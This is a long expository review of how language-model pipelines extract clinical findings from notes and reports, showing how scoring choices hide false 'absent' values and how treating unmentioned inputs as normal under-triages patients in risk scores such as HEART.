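Pipelines can also make the opposite error, turning a documented denial into "unspecified". *sebis at CRF Filling 2026* (Sommer, Till and Matthes, 2026) describes a pipeline whose design allows this. It fills in a research form about patients who arrive at an Italian emergency department short of breath. For each field, the model first decides whether the note contains any information about it. If the model answers "y", a second prompt asks it to choose a value, but if it answers "n", the software records "unknown".

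The first prompt defines "y" as "Yes (present)" and "n" as "No (absent)", and tells the model to pay attention to negations. If a note reads "no chronic lung disease", the model should first answer "y", because the note contains information about the disease, and the second prompt should then produce "certainly not chronic". But a model could easily answer "n" because the disease is absent, and the software would then record "unknown". Sommer and colleagues didn't count such cases, and the worked examples in their prompt may prevent some of them.

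The team was more concerned about invented values. *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms* (2026), which describes the form, reports that it has 134 fields and that well over 120 of them should be "unknown" for an average note. The model, MedGemma-27B, could invent a value for any of these. The next table shows its results in a small development test. The published rates in each row add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of the three outcomes shown, excluding fields that the model correctly marked "unknown".

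| Version | Right values | False positives | Missed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 7% | 92% | 0.3% |
| Single prompt with worked examples | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Two steps with worked examples | 41% | 45% | 15% |

Without examples or a first step, the model supplied far more false values than correct ones. Adding the first step to the version with examples reduced false positives but increased missed values, perhaps because the step sometimes discards real information. Sommer and colleagues report that the remaining false positives often came from negated or loosely related mentions, so some had a basis in the text.

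### The endometriosis study

Li and colleagues tested a complete pipeline of this kind on their 49 ultrasound reports about endometriosis, in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows outside it. The form had 185 fields, 157 of them categorical. They ran three models on a personal computer with one graphics card, then compared the answers from the models and a clinical research assistant with a reference standard that experts had checked.

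| Extractor | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between reports |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss:20b | 86.02% | 6.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.53% | 4.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.89% | 4.68 |
| Research assistant | 98.40% | 2.13 |

At 86.02% accuracy, a form this long has about 26 wrong fields per report, compared with three for the assistant. The assistant's errors were mostly clerical. A common one was reading a nodule's three dimensions correctly but not splitting them across three fields.

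The best model, gpt-oss:20b, scored 97.3% on dates, 92.7% on numbers, 80.0% on free text and 77.3% on categorical fields. Since most of the fields are categorical, these scores should average about 78%, but the overall score is 86%. The team may have left some fields out of the breakdown, such as those that both the model and the reference standard marked as not mentioned, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The ranking of field types is therefore more trustworthy than the exact gaps between them.

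In a few reports, the same model's accuracy fell below 65%, which means at least 65 wrong fields. Some of these reports had unusual formatting, which caused one error after another. Others contained many denied or conditional findings.

The team also tried a prompt that named the seven most clinically important fields. Accuracy rose from 87.0% to 88.8%, a small change given that the standard deviation between reports was more than six percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect the model's limits more than gaps in its instructions. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because naming the important fields doesn't tell a model how to code a finding that the report never mentions.

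The study can't show how often an unspecified finding became absent. The scoring, like the clean-up step, treated 0 and "NA" as the same state where each could mean "not detected" or "not recorded". If a sonographer never looked for a nodule and the model answered that there wasn't one, the answer could still count as right. The team also doesn't report negation errors separately. Misread denials, unmatched synonyms and omissions all contribute to the same 77.3%.

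### Stronger models

The models in the endometriosis study were small, so a hospital using a leading commercial model should expect fewer errors overall. In the competition that Sommer and colleagues entered, a closed commercial model won with a macro F1 of 0.68 on the English notes, compared with 0.55 for their local MedGemma pipeline. The winner was clearly better but still far from reliable on a form where most answers are "unknown".

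Hart and Bergamaschi (2026), in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, tested seven models on 90 breast cancer pathology reports. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, extracting 87.7% of 6,651 documented values correctly, and Llama 3.3 70B did worst, with 61.8%. Gemini had found 97.8% of the values in synthetic test cases, so the real reports were harder. Gemini missed or misread the other 820 values in the real reports, but the study didn't measure how many values it invented, because the reference standard covered only fields that had a value in those reports.

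Murin's comparison of gpt-5.4 with gpt-5.4-nano is more informative about findings that the text doesn't mention. Murin used kappa to measure agreement on 1,500 discharge summaries, first with all three values separate and then with "no" and "not documented" merged.

| Comparison | Median kappa, three values | Median kappa, merged |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano, different prompts | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| gpt-5.4, different prompts | 0.68 | 0.91 |
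| gpt-5.4 against nano, same prompt | 0.32 to 0.43 | 0.68 to 0.70 |

The larger model was much more consistent than the smaller one when "no" and "not documented" were merged, but this advantage disappeared when they were kept apart. The larger model was therefore more consistent about whether the patient had a finding, but not about whether the text said the finding was absent. The two models also often disagreed when given the same prompt, so if a hospital switches models, many of its "no" values could become "not documented", or the reverse.

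No human checked the summaries, so kappa here measures only consistency between prompts, and two prompts can give the same wrong answer. When their answers about the same summary differ, at least one must be wrong under any single definition of "no".

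## How the errors are measured, and how accuracy hides them

Researchers can score the same answers in several ways, and some of these give a perfect score to a system that records every unspecified finding as absent.

### One hundred reports

Suppose a researcher checks the pneumothorax field for 100 chest X-ray reports. The radiologist reported a pneumothorax in 10 of them, ruled one out in 30 and wrote nothing about it in 60. The extraction system gets the first 40 right but records all 60 silent reports as "absent". Researchers call a table of such results a confusion matrix:

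| | System: present | System: absent | System: unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: present | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference: absent | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Reference: unspecified | 0 | 60 | 0 |

If the researcher asks only whether the finding is present, "absent" and "unspecified" count as the same answer and the system scores 100%. If the researcher drops the 60 reports that don't mention the finding because they contain nothing to extract, the system again scores 100% (40 out of 40). If each answer has to match the correct one of the three statuses, the system scores 40%.

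Precision and recall for each status help to locate the problem. Recall for "absent" is 100%, because the system caught all 30 denials. Precision for "absent" is 30 out of 90, or 33%, so two out of three denials in the database are ones that no radiologist wrote. Kappa is low as well. The system and the reference standard would agree on 28% of the reports by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0), so

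kappa = (0.40 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) ≈ 0.17

Accuracy on three statuses can mislead too. The next table adds a useless program that returns "unspecified" for every report. Macro F1 counts a status as zero if a program never gets it right.

| Measure | Records silence as "absent" | Always returns "unspecified" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, present or not | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy, silent reports dropped | 100% | 0% |
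| Accuracy, three statuses | 40% | 60% |
| Kappa, three statuses | 0.17 | 0 |
| Macro F1, three statuses | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The useless program never finds a pneumothorax, yet it has the higher accuracy on three statuses because most of the reports don't mention pneumothorax. Kappa and macro F1 correctly rank the other program higher.

Real studies use both of the rules that give 100%. De Jesus and colleagues merged absent and unspecified findings in their reference standard for Brazilian clinic notes. More recently, *One state, many questions* (2026) dropped silent reports. For that project, the language model gpt-6-luna extracted 17 fields from 8,138 pathology reports, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently extracted them again from 320 of the reports. On the categorical fields, the two models agreed on 97% to 100% of the reports "where both give a value", with 8 contradictions in 1,100 pairs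 of values. In the remaining disagreements, one model gave a value and the other left the field blank. If a report didn't mention necrosis (dead tissue), and one model recorded it as absent while the other correctly left the field blank, the error would not lower the agreement rate.

Dropping reports that didn't mention a finding made sense for that project, which used the labels to test a system that examines tissue slides. A report that doesn't mention necrosis provides no answer to compare with the slide. The extraction program also had to support every value with an exact quotation, which makes it less likely to record a finding as absent when the report doesn't mention it. But the percentage measures how well the models read what pathologists wrote, not how they handle unmentioned findings, and most reports didn't mention most of the findings. Pathologists gave a tumour grade in 67%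 of the reports but mentioned necrosis in only 20% and immune cells in the tumour in 3%.

### Easy fields raise the average

Scoring rules differ on whether a field that is correctly left blank earns credit. *ExtractBench* gives credit for it, and inventing a value for a field that should be blank lowers both precision and recall. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset of items extracted from American discharge summaries, gives no credit for blanks. Its accuracy is the number of correct items divided by the total number of correct, wrong and missed items. This suits an open-ended list, because nobody can count the items a model was right not to list. On a form with fixed fields, "unspecified" is a real answer and should earn credit, but the average score then depends on how many fields are blank.

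On the Italian emergency form, a program that wrote "unknown" in every field would be right about 90% of the time. Accuracy can be just as misleading when "absent" is the common answer. Passweg and colleagues tested whether their models were at most five percentage points less accurate than people at finding metastases in German reports. Because metastases were rare, a model that never reported one would have scored 92.7%, so a five-point margin on overall accuracy barely separates such a model from a good one.

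The simplest remedy is to score filled and blank fields separately. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system at the university hospital in Essen, Germany, that searches a patient's whole record to fill in a form. The form had 74 fields, and physicians checked the answers for 99 lymphoma patients. They accepted 96.4% of the 4,440 filled fields and 96.8% of the 2,886 blank ones, or 96.5% of all 7,326 answers, so including the blank fields barely raised the overall rate.

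Even so, when the system left a date blank, it was right only 69.8% of the time, which the 96.8% figure hides. In the other cases, a date did exist. The physicians may also have missed some errors in blank fields, since checking a quoted passage is easier than searching a long record for something the system didn't find.

Average accuracy also depends on how researchers weight the answers. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance on clinical registry* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested two Claude models on 232 questions for an American heart registry, using the records of 25 patients. The models were right 89.6% of the time when every answer counted equally, but 84.0% when every question counted equally. The first figure is higher because easy questions, such as the patient's sex, apply to almost everyone, while many harder ones apply to only a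 few patients.

Neither average shows a hospital which fields are unreliable. The models were right about diabetes and high blood pressure in every patient, but about a previous heart attack in only 68%, and they gave the correct reason for the visit to the heart catheter lab in 12%. Each percentage is rough because there were only 25 patients, but the gap between 100% and 12% is too large to be chance. Matheson and colleagues recommend reporting results by question and by type of question.

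Macro F1 gives rare statuses more weight than plain accuracy does. In the French hospital study, Dong and colleagues trained a classifier whose macro F1 was above 0.94 for five of six conditions. For the sixth, family history of cancer, it scored only 0.73, while hand-written rules scored 0.94. One status for that condition was very rare in the training sentences, and mistakes on a rare status hardly affect accuracy, so accuracy alone could have hidden the failure.

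### Small errors add up across a report

A researcher counting pleural effusions needs only one field per report to be right, but a registry needs the whole record to be right, which happens much less often. If each of n fields is right with probability p, and errors in different fields are independent, the whole record is right with probability pⁿ. With 29 fields at 98.6% each, that is about 66%.

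Kreutzer and colleagues published both kinds of accuracy for their limb X-ray reports, so the formula's predictions can be compared with their results. The predictions here use their exact counts.

| Reports | Labels per report | Labels right | Predicted share fully right (pⁿ) | Actual share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aachen, clavicle | 26 | 98.8% | 73.9% | 78.5% |
| Aachen, elbow | 29 | 98.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
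| Aachen, thumb | 25 | 99.0% | 78.6% | 85.5% |
| Cologne, clavicle | 26 | 98.6% | 68.4% | 72.7% |
| Cologne, elbow | 29 | 98.4% | 63.3% | 71.3% |
| Cologne, thumb | 25 | 98.1% | 61.2% | 73.7% |

The formula overestimated the share of reports with errors every time, by 4 to 13 percentage points, because errors cluster in the same reports. The 311 wrong elbow labels in Aachen were all in 191 of the 745 reports. One likely reason is that some labels overlap. The elbow template has separate labels for any fracture, a fracture of the radius and a fracture of the radial head, so one misread sentence can produce three wrong labels. Still, about a quarter of the elbow reports contained at least one error, even though 98.6% of the labels were correct.

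For the Essen form, the formula predicts that 7.4% of patients would have all 74 fields right, and 7 of the 99 patients did. The close match is partly luck, because two kinds of clustering had opposite effects. When errors cluster in a few patients, as in Aachen, more records are fully right than the formula predicts, but when they cluster in a few fields, fewer are, because almost every patient then has a mistake somewhere. In Essen, ten of the 74 fields accounted for 182 of the 253 rejected answers. The worst field was the date of death or last follow-up, which the physicians accepted for only 55 patients.

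"Report-level accuracy" is also defined differently across papers. Kreutzer and colleagues use it for the share of reports with every label right, while Li and colleagues, in the endometriosis study, use it for the average share of fields that are right in a report. A score of 86% would be excellent under the first definition, but the endometriosis model that scored 86% under the second got about 26 fields wrong per report.

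### The same labels at 29%, 91% and 98%

On real reports, the choice of scoring rule can change a result by almost 70 percentage points. In *GreenRFM*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) used ByteDance's language model Doubao to label 30 findings in abdominal CT reports, then trained an image-reading system on the labels. Doubao could answer 1 for present, 0 for absent, or −1 if the report was ambiguous or lacked information, so −1 merges uncertain and unspecified findings. The reports came from Merlin, a public collection that already had official labels, and the team compared Doubao's labels with the official ones under three scoring rules.

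| Rule | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All three labels must match | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Drop uncertain or missing labels (−1) | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Count −1 as absent | 0.91 | 0.43 |

Counting −1 as absent can only remove mismatches between a −1 and a 0. It raised accuracy from 0.29 to 0.91, so about 62% of comparisons must have been such mismatches. In the remaining 9%, the two sets disagreed about whether the finding was present. Murin found a similar pattern in discharge summaries, where most disagreements between prompts were over "no" versus "not documented".

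Many of these mismatches probably come from how the Merlin team made the official labels. According to *Merlin* (2024), the team listed phrases for each finding, such as "large volume ascites present" and "no ascites" (ascites is fluid in the abdomen), and searched the reports for them. It then balanced the positive and negative examples for each finding and checked them by hand. This is a sensible way to build a test set, but it leaves some findings unlabeled. A radiologist might rule out ascites in words that aren't on the list, or in a report that the team left out to keep the numbers equal. Doubao could then correctly answer "absent" where there was no official label.

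The evidence for such gaps is stronger for present findings. When −1 was counted as absent, Doubao's precision for "present" was 0.33 and its recall was 0.97, so it marked roughly three times as many findings present as the official labels did. When every −1 was dropped, its precision was 0.95, so almost all the extra findings were in reports with no definite official label for them. A radiologist checked 240 of Doubao's "present" labels and found 233 correct, so most of the extra findings were probably real.

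Nobody has done the equivalent check for absent findings. Some of the reports without an official label must have contained nothing about the finding, so "absent" would be the wrong answer for them. The official labels can't separate those reports from ones with a denial that the phrase search missed. The score of 0.29 therefore greatly exaggerates Doubao's errors, but the score of 0.98 leaves out the reports in which Doubao could have marked an unmentioned finding as absent.

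The share of reports dropped also varies greatly between findings. The team used the same method to label 29,377 chest CT reports from a hospital in Anhui, China. The label was −1 in 92% of the reports for hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest), but in only 1% for pleural effusion, which radiologists there nearly always mention. A score that excludes the −1 labels would cover 99% of the reports for effusion and 8% for hernia.

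### A radiologist checks 565 labels

For the audit, a board-certified radiologist labelled 565 findings in the Merlin reports using the same three values. The rows show the radiologist's labels and the columns show Doubao's.

| | Doubao: present | Doubao: absent | Doubao: uncertain or missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist: present | 233 | 25 | 82 | 340 |
| Radiologist: absent | 3 | 132 | 36 | 171 |
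| Radiologist: uncertain or missing | 4 | 11 | 39 | 54 |
| Total | 240 | 168 | 157 | 565 |

The team reports a sensitivity of 0.903 (233 of 258), which leaves out the 82 findings that the radiologist called present and Doubao labelled −1. If those count as misses, Doubao found 233 of 340, or 69%. Both figures are correct. Which one matters depends on what happens to the −1 labels, because the 82 findings are lost if software counts them as absent but not if a person reviews them.

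The radiologist agreed with 97% of Doubao's "present" labels, 79% of its "absent" labels and only 25% of its −1 labels.

These percentages describe the sample better than the full collection. For each of the 30 findings, the team sampled up to eight reports that Doubao had labelled present, six labelled absent and six labelled −1. Sampling by label gives a fair estimate of how often each label is right, but not of the share of present findings that Doubao caught, because that share depends on how many −1 labels the whole collection contains.

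Some of the 82 misses come from differences in convention. In the team's example, a report mentions a "renal cyst". The form has a separate field for dark areas in the kidney on CT, and the radiologist marked it present because a cyst looks like one. Doubao was instructed to answer "present" only for explicit findings, and it answered −1 because the report didn't describe a dark area. The radiologist and Doubao also worked from different text, Doubao from the report and the radiologist from an extract of at most three sentences around the keyword.

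The team then tried a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on the same 565 findings. With Doubao's prompt, it agreed with the radiologist on 78.0% of them, compared with 71.5% for Doubao. Adding six rules based on Doubao's mistakes raised this to 91.7%, which is likely to be optimistic because the team wrote the rules after seeing the answers for these findings. One rule was to count hedged findings as present. That is a convention rather than a reading skill, so much of the earlier disagreement was probably about conventions. The usual two-way score, which drops unclear labels, would have hidden most of the improvement from the rules. F1 rose only from 0.982 to 0.985, while kappa on all three labels rose from 0.654 to 0.844.

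The audit is less informative about false denials. Of the 54 findings that the radiologist called uncertain or missing, Doubao labelled 11 absent, or about one in five. But the team sampled only reports with a sentence that named the finding, so most of the 54 were probably hedged rather than unmentioned. The audit therefore can't measure how often Doubao answers "absent" when a report doesn't mention the finding, which is the error in the 100-report example.

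The Anhui labels may mark findings as absent when the reports never mentioned them. Radiologists at that hospital don't routinely report "mosaic attenuation", a patchy pattern in the lungs, yet the labels mark it as absent in 1,546 reports and present in only 31. Some of the 1,546 may be fair readings of general statements such as "lungs normal", but others may have no basis in the report. Somebody would have to read a sample to find out. The team kept only those fields on which Doubao and a second model, Qwen, agreed in over 90% of cases, but this check might miss the error because both models could mark unmentioned findings as absent.

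### When annotators disagree

People also disagree about the right status, and common measures of their agreement can mislead. Suppose two annotators look for a rare finding in 100 reports. Both mark it present in one report, each alone marks it present in two more, and both mark it not present in the other 95. They agree on 96% of the reports, but kappa is only 0.31, because two people who answer "present" this rarely would agree on about 94% by chance.

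Researchers call this the kappa paradox, and some use Gwet's AC1 instead. AC1 has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of reports marked present. Here π is 0.03, chance agreement is about 6%, and AC1 is 0.96. Trujillo, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose AC1 for this reason in *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, when physicians reviewed 300 ambulance records of children in cardiac arrest. AC1 was 0.96 for wrong doses of epinephrine and 0.85 for late doses.

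AC1 can overstate agreement, just as kappa can understate it. In the invented example, AC1 is 0.96 even though the annotators agreed on only one of the five reports that either of them marked present. The four counts give more information than either measure.

Trujillo and colleagues found that the physicians disagreed mostly because cases were truly ambiguous, such as those close to the ten-minute limit for a late dose. For the London prostate study, Huang and colleagues plan to sort every mismatch between the model and the human reference standard into ambiguous source text, annotator error or extraction error. A better prompt can fix only extraction errors, and ambiguous text limits how well any system can score.

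Matheson and colleagues argue that ambiguity doesn't explain the worst scores in their registry study. The models answered the two hardest questions correctly only 12% to 20% of the time, while the two human abstractors agreed on about 98% of answers overall. They reason that if the right answers were open to dispute, the abstractors should have disagreed nearly as often as the models erred. This is suggestive, but the team didn't record agreement by question type. The six lowest-scoring questions account for at most 150 of the 4,214 answers, so the abstractors could have disagreed on half of those and still agreed on 98% overall.

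A reference standard can also describe the patient instead of the text. For their test sets, Kreutzer and colleagues didn't allow "uncertain" as a final label. When a report's wording was uncertain, the student checked later images and chose "true" or "false". That is right for testing an image classifier, but a language model that reads "possible fracture" and correctly answers "uncertain" matches neither label.

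### What a study should report

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Disease* (2025), a comparison of programs that label CT reports, concludes that yes-or-no labels alone can't capture the full nuance of what radiologists write. The same is true of a single accuracy score. A study of clinical extraction should include:

- The full confusion matrix, with present, absent, uncertain and unspecified as separate rows and columns. Readers can calculate almost everything else from it, as they can with the 233 out of 340 in the GreenRFM audit.
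- Precision and recall for each status, with the counts behind them. Low precision for "absent" and low recall for "unspecified" are the signs of a system that invents denials.
- Report-level accuracy, meaning the share of reports with every field right, and the number of fields per report.
- Results for each field, or at least each type of field, since a few hard fields can account for most of the errors.
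- The number of answers left out of the scoring, and why. This includes technical failures. Huang and colleagues plan to code a patient as missing on every field if extraction keeps failing, and Murin excluded records that failed the format check. Neither kind of failure is a silent report.
- How the team chose the reports, and whether the sample includes ones that don't mention the finding. A sample drawn by keyword can't measure false denials in silent reports.
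- The annotators' rules for hedges, implied denials and silence, and how often they agreed on each status before settling their differences.

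## How a wrong status changes decisions about a patient

A wrong status can harm a patient only if someone acts on it. The argument that false denials do more harm than overall accuracy suggests has four premises:

1. Some fields decide what a doctor does next.
2. Reading silence as absence lowers estimates of risk, so these errors don't cancel out across patients.
3. A false "absent" looks like any other value, so nobody has a reason to ask about the finding.
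4. Average accuracy gives every field the same weight, so a few such errors barely lower it.

The best evidence on how a wrong status changes decisions comes from clinical risk scores. Their thresholds are published, so a researcher can work out exactly when a wrong input changes the decision.

### Fields that decide an action

Doctors use PERC, a list of eight criteria, for patients who seem unlikely to have a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). If a patient meets all eight, the doctor can rule out a clot without further tests. One criterion is that the patient hasn't coughed up blood. If the note doesn't mention coughing up blood and a language model records it as absent, a patient who meets the other seven criteria may not be tested for a clot.

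In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how extraction errors affect calculated results. A small language model filled in the inputs of 55 medical calculators from patient notes, and ordinary code did the arithmetic. The model got 97.47% of the inputs right, but the system got only 86.73% of 1,100 final answers right. One patient, a 47-year-old man, had diabetes and high blood pressure and took atorvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol. The model didn't infer high cholesterol from the drug and recorded that condition as false, so the code counted two risk factors instead of three and gave him a HEART score of 4 instead of 5.

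The gap between the two percentages overstates the effect of extraction errors, because 66 of the 146 wrong answers came from faults in the calculator code. The man's wrong score wouldn't have changed his risk category, since scores of 4 and 5 are both moderate risk. A single input changes the decision only when the other inputs leave the patient close to a threshold.

### Working out every score still possible

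Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician in Chile, built a method that checks for this. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads the note and marks each input as present (with its value), absent or unknown.
2. Code works out every score the patient could still have, given the unknown inputs.
3. If all those scores fall in the same risk category, the code returns that category and asks nothing.
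4. If they don't, the code asks the doctor about an unknown input that could change the category, then recalculates.
5. If no available answer can settle the category, the code declines to choose one.

The HEART score, for example, gives 0 to 2 points for each of five items: the patient's history, the electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. If a note documents 2 points from the other four items but omits the troponin result, the final score could be 2, 3 or 4. Scores of 2 and 3 are low risk but 4 is moderate, so the code prompts for the result. If those four items total 0 points, the final score can be at most 2, which is low risk, so the code doesn't prompt for it.

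The table extends the example to every possible number of documented points. The last column is the chance that assuming a normal troponin puts the patient in too low a category. It uses the study's assumptions that 75% of patients have a normal result, 15% have a result worth 1 point and 10% have a result worth 2.

| Documented points | Possible scores | Possible risk | Ask about troponin? | Chance that "normal" gives too low a category |
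|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–2 | low | no | 0% |
| 1 | 1–3 | low | no | 0% |
| 2 | 2–4 | low or moderate | yes | 10% |
| 3 | 3–5 | low or moderate | yes | 25% |
| 4 | 4–6 | moderate | no | 0% |
| 5 | 5–7 | moderate or high | yes | 10% |
| 6 | 6–8 | moderate or high | yes | 25% |
| 7 | 7–9 | high | no | 0% |
| 8 | 8–10 | high | no | 0% |

A low HEART score supports sending the patient home, while a moderate one usually leads to observation and more tests. If software assumed a normal troponin for patients with 2 documented points, it would be right nine times out of ten. It would under-triage the tenth patient, placing them in a lower-risk category than the true one.

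No patient in the table can end up in too high a category, because an input that counts as zero can't raise a score. The second premise therefore holds for any score that only adds points for abnormal findings, but not for scores that add points when a finding is absent. FeverPAIN, a score for sore throats, adds a point if the patient has no cough or cold, so recording an unmentioned cough as "no cough" would raise the score.

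### The trial with 1,200 synthetic patients

To find out how often this happens, Vera Zúñiga used a program to generate 1,200 emergency patients, 200 for each of six calculators. These were HEART, PERC, the Wells score (also for pulmonary embolism), CURB-65 (pneumonia), qSOFA (suspected sepsis) and Cockcroft-Gault, which estimates kidney function so that doctors can adjust drug doses. Each input had a 30% chance of being left out of the note. The program selected cases so that the documented facts were enough to determine the risk category for exactly half of the patients.

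Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes from fact sheets. Some notes contained traps, such as denials, readings from an earlier visit and illnesses implied only by a drug. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, then extracted the inputs. A simulated doctor who knew the full facts answered any questions, but 10% of troponin results weren't ready yet.

The trial compared four approaches. One asked about every missing input, one used the bounds method described above, and one treated missing inputs as normal. The fourth was an agent, Claude Opus 5.5, which read the note itself and decided when to ask a question, run the calculator or answer.

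| | Ask about everything | Bounds method | Missing counts as normal | Opus 5.5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right category | 99.4% | 99.4% | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Questions per patient | 1.78 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Questions that couldn't change the category | 48.1% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Answered before the facts settled the category | 0% | 0% | 40.0% | 0.2% |
| Under-triaged patients | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.1% |

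Treating missing inputs as normal led to under-triage of about 102 of the 1,200 patients, compared with about one for the bounds method. When Vera Zúñiga replaced Haiku with a perfect extractor, the missing-is-normal rule got 91.8% of categories right and under-triaged the other 8.2%, with no over-triage to offset it.

The decision to make half the cases unsettled doesn't explain the result. In fresh sets of patients, adjusted to the share of unsettled cases that would occur naturally, the rule did slightly worse at the same rate of missing inputs:

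| Inputs missing from the note | Notes that leave the category open | Right category, missing counts as normal | Right category, bounds method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 61% | 89.9% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 82% | 82.4% | 99.4% |

The agent is also a language model, but it almost never made this mistake. The danger in this trial came from the rule for handling missing inputs, which a developer chooses. A capable model without that rule was about as safe as the bounds method.

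### What the extractors got wrong

The two real extractors in the trial made opposite errors, which makes them a good test of the third premise. Haiku marked an undocumented input as absent about once in every 45 patients. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model that ran on a laptop, missed 17% of the denials in the notes and marked those inputs as unknown.

| Extractor, with the bounds method | Right category | Questions per patient |
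|---|---|---|
| Perfect extractor | 99.8% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.8% | 1.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.4% | 0.92 |

Because of Qwen's errors, the doctor had to answer an extra question for about every third patient, but accuracy didn't fall, because the code prompted for the inputs Qwen had missed. Haiku's errors were much rarer, yet they account for most of its small loss of accuracy, because the code didn't prompt for inputs already marked absent. The software rejects any value without a quotation from the note, so Haiku must have quoted real but irrelevant passages when it wrongly marked findings absent.

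Vera Zúñiga also had the code ask the doctor to confirm a value if it could change the category and Haiku's confidence in it was below 0.9. This raised accuracy from 99.4% to 99.7%, but Haiku made so few errors that the difference could be due to chance. Raising the threshold to 0.99 caught 19 errors instead of 9 but nearly doubled the number of questions.

### When accuracy favours the riskier method

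A second version of the trial used a less helpful doctor, who couldn't answer 10% of the questions, answered 5% wrongly and gave a quarter of the numbers as a range. Treating missing inputs as normal was now the most accurate method, with 88.0% of categories right, compared with 87.0% for the bounds method and 83.5% for the agent. But it still under-triaged 8.4% of patients, compared with 0.3% for the bounds method and 0.5% for the agent.

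The missing-is-normal rule scored well because it rarely asked questions, so it rarely needed an answer that the doctor couldn't give. The bounds method gave no category when it couldn't get the answer it needed, and the study counted every such case as an error. When the bounds method did give a category, it was right about 97% of the time, compared with 89% to 91% for the missing-is-normal rule. A hospital that compared the two on overall accuracy would have chosen the missing-is-normal rule, which under-triages one patient in twelve.

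This supports a slightly different form of the fourth premise. Here, averaging over patients instead of fields still hid the problem, because "I can't tell" and "low risk" counted as equally bad answers for a patient at moderate risk.

### The benchmark that counts silence as "no"

The missing-is-normal rule comes from *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the standard test of medical calculation. The test pairs each of 1,047 patient notes with a question, such as "What is this patient's HEART score?", and a single right answer. GPT-4 first extracted the inputs and could mark any of them "Not Mentioned". The code that calculated the answers then treated every unmentioned yes-or-no finding as false.

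In the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which doctors use for bleeding in the stomach or upper gut, this rule applies to black stools, fainting, liver disease and heart failure. Together these findings are worth 7 points, and a patient whose note mentions none of them gets 0 points for them.

The rule is practical because a test needs an answer key. The team also limited the rule's effect by keeping only notes that contained every numerical input and at least half of all the inputs. But a model gets no credit for answering that the note doesn't contain enough information, even if a careful doctor would say the same.

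In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025, revised 2026), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues checked the original answer key by having five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer. They accepted a result if at least four copies agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth was close. They concluded that at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. Of the 887 cases with an accepted result, 66 (7.4%) had no valid answer, because the note lacked the information or the question didn't fit the patient. Physicians who worked through 50 of the most disputed cases agreed with the new answers 74% of the time and with the originals 20% of the time. Ye and colleagues recommend giving models credit for declining to answer questions that have no valid answer.

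Errors in an answer key can also spread to new models, because developers use benchmarks for training. The same team trained one copy of a small model on the original answers and another on the recalculated ones. On the 50 cases that physicians had worked through, the first copy was right 38.4% of the time and the second 51.9%. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the rule about silence from the effects of the other errors in the key.

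*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) found over 20 errors in the calculator code, including faults in HEART and CURB-65. In the Charlson index, a measure of chronic illness, a programmer had misspelled "disease" in the name of the liver disease input, so patients with liver disease got no points for it. This has the same effect as wrongly recording the disease as absent. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) reports that 28 of the 55 calculator descriptions supplied to models were wrong or incomplete.

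Krohn-Grimberghe also argues that the benchmark mainly tests whether models remember formulas. Adding the formula to the prompt raised one model's score from 51.9% to 81.5%, and Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that reading the note correctly accounts for only 3 to 5 percentage points of the difficulty. That estimate can't include the error of treating an unmentioned finding as absent, because a model that makes this error matches the answer key.

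### Real case reports

Vera Zúñiga also applied the bounds method to 584 published case reports from a corrected version of the benchmark. The documented facts, as extracted by Haiku, determined the risk category in only 52% of them. The last column shows how often the category was right when missing inputs were treated as normal.

| Calculator | Reports | Facts settled the category | Right when missing counts as normal |
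|---|---|---|---|
| PERC | 124 | 90% | 94% |
| Cockcroft-Gault | 125 | 88% | 71% |
| CURB-65 | 85 | 49% | 82% |
| Wells | 125 | 19% | 81% |
| HEART | 125 | 13% | 22% |
| All | 584 | 52% | 69% |

PERC probably does well because a patient who fails one criterion fails the whole test, whatever the report says about the others. HEART needs several inputs that a case report may not give, including how strongly the patient's account of the pain suggested a heart problem.

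The 52% could be too high or too low for everyday notes. The benchmark includes only the more complete reports, and less complete ones would settle fewer categories. But an emergency doctor who plans to calculate a HEART score is more likely to write down the information required for it than a doctor describing a rare case for a journal.

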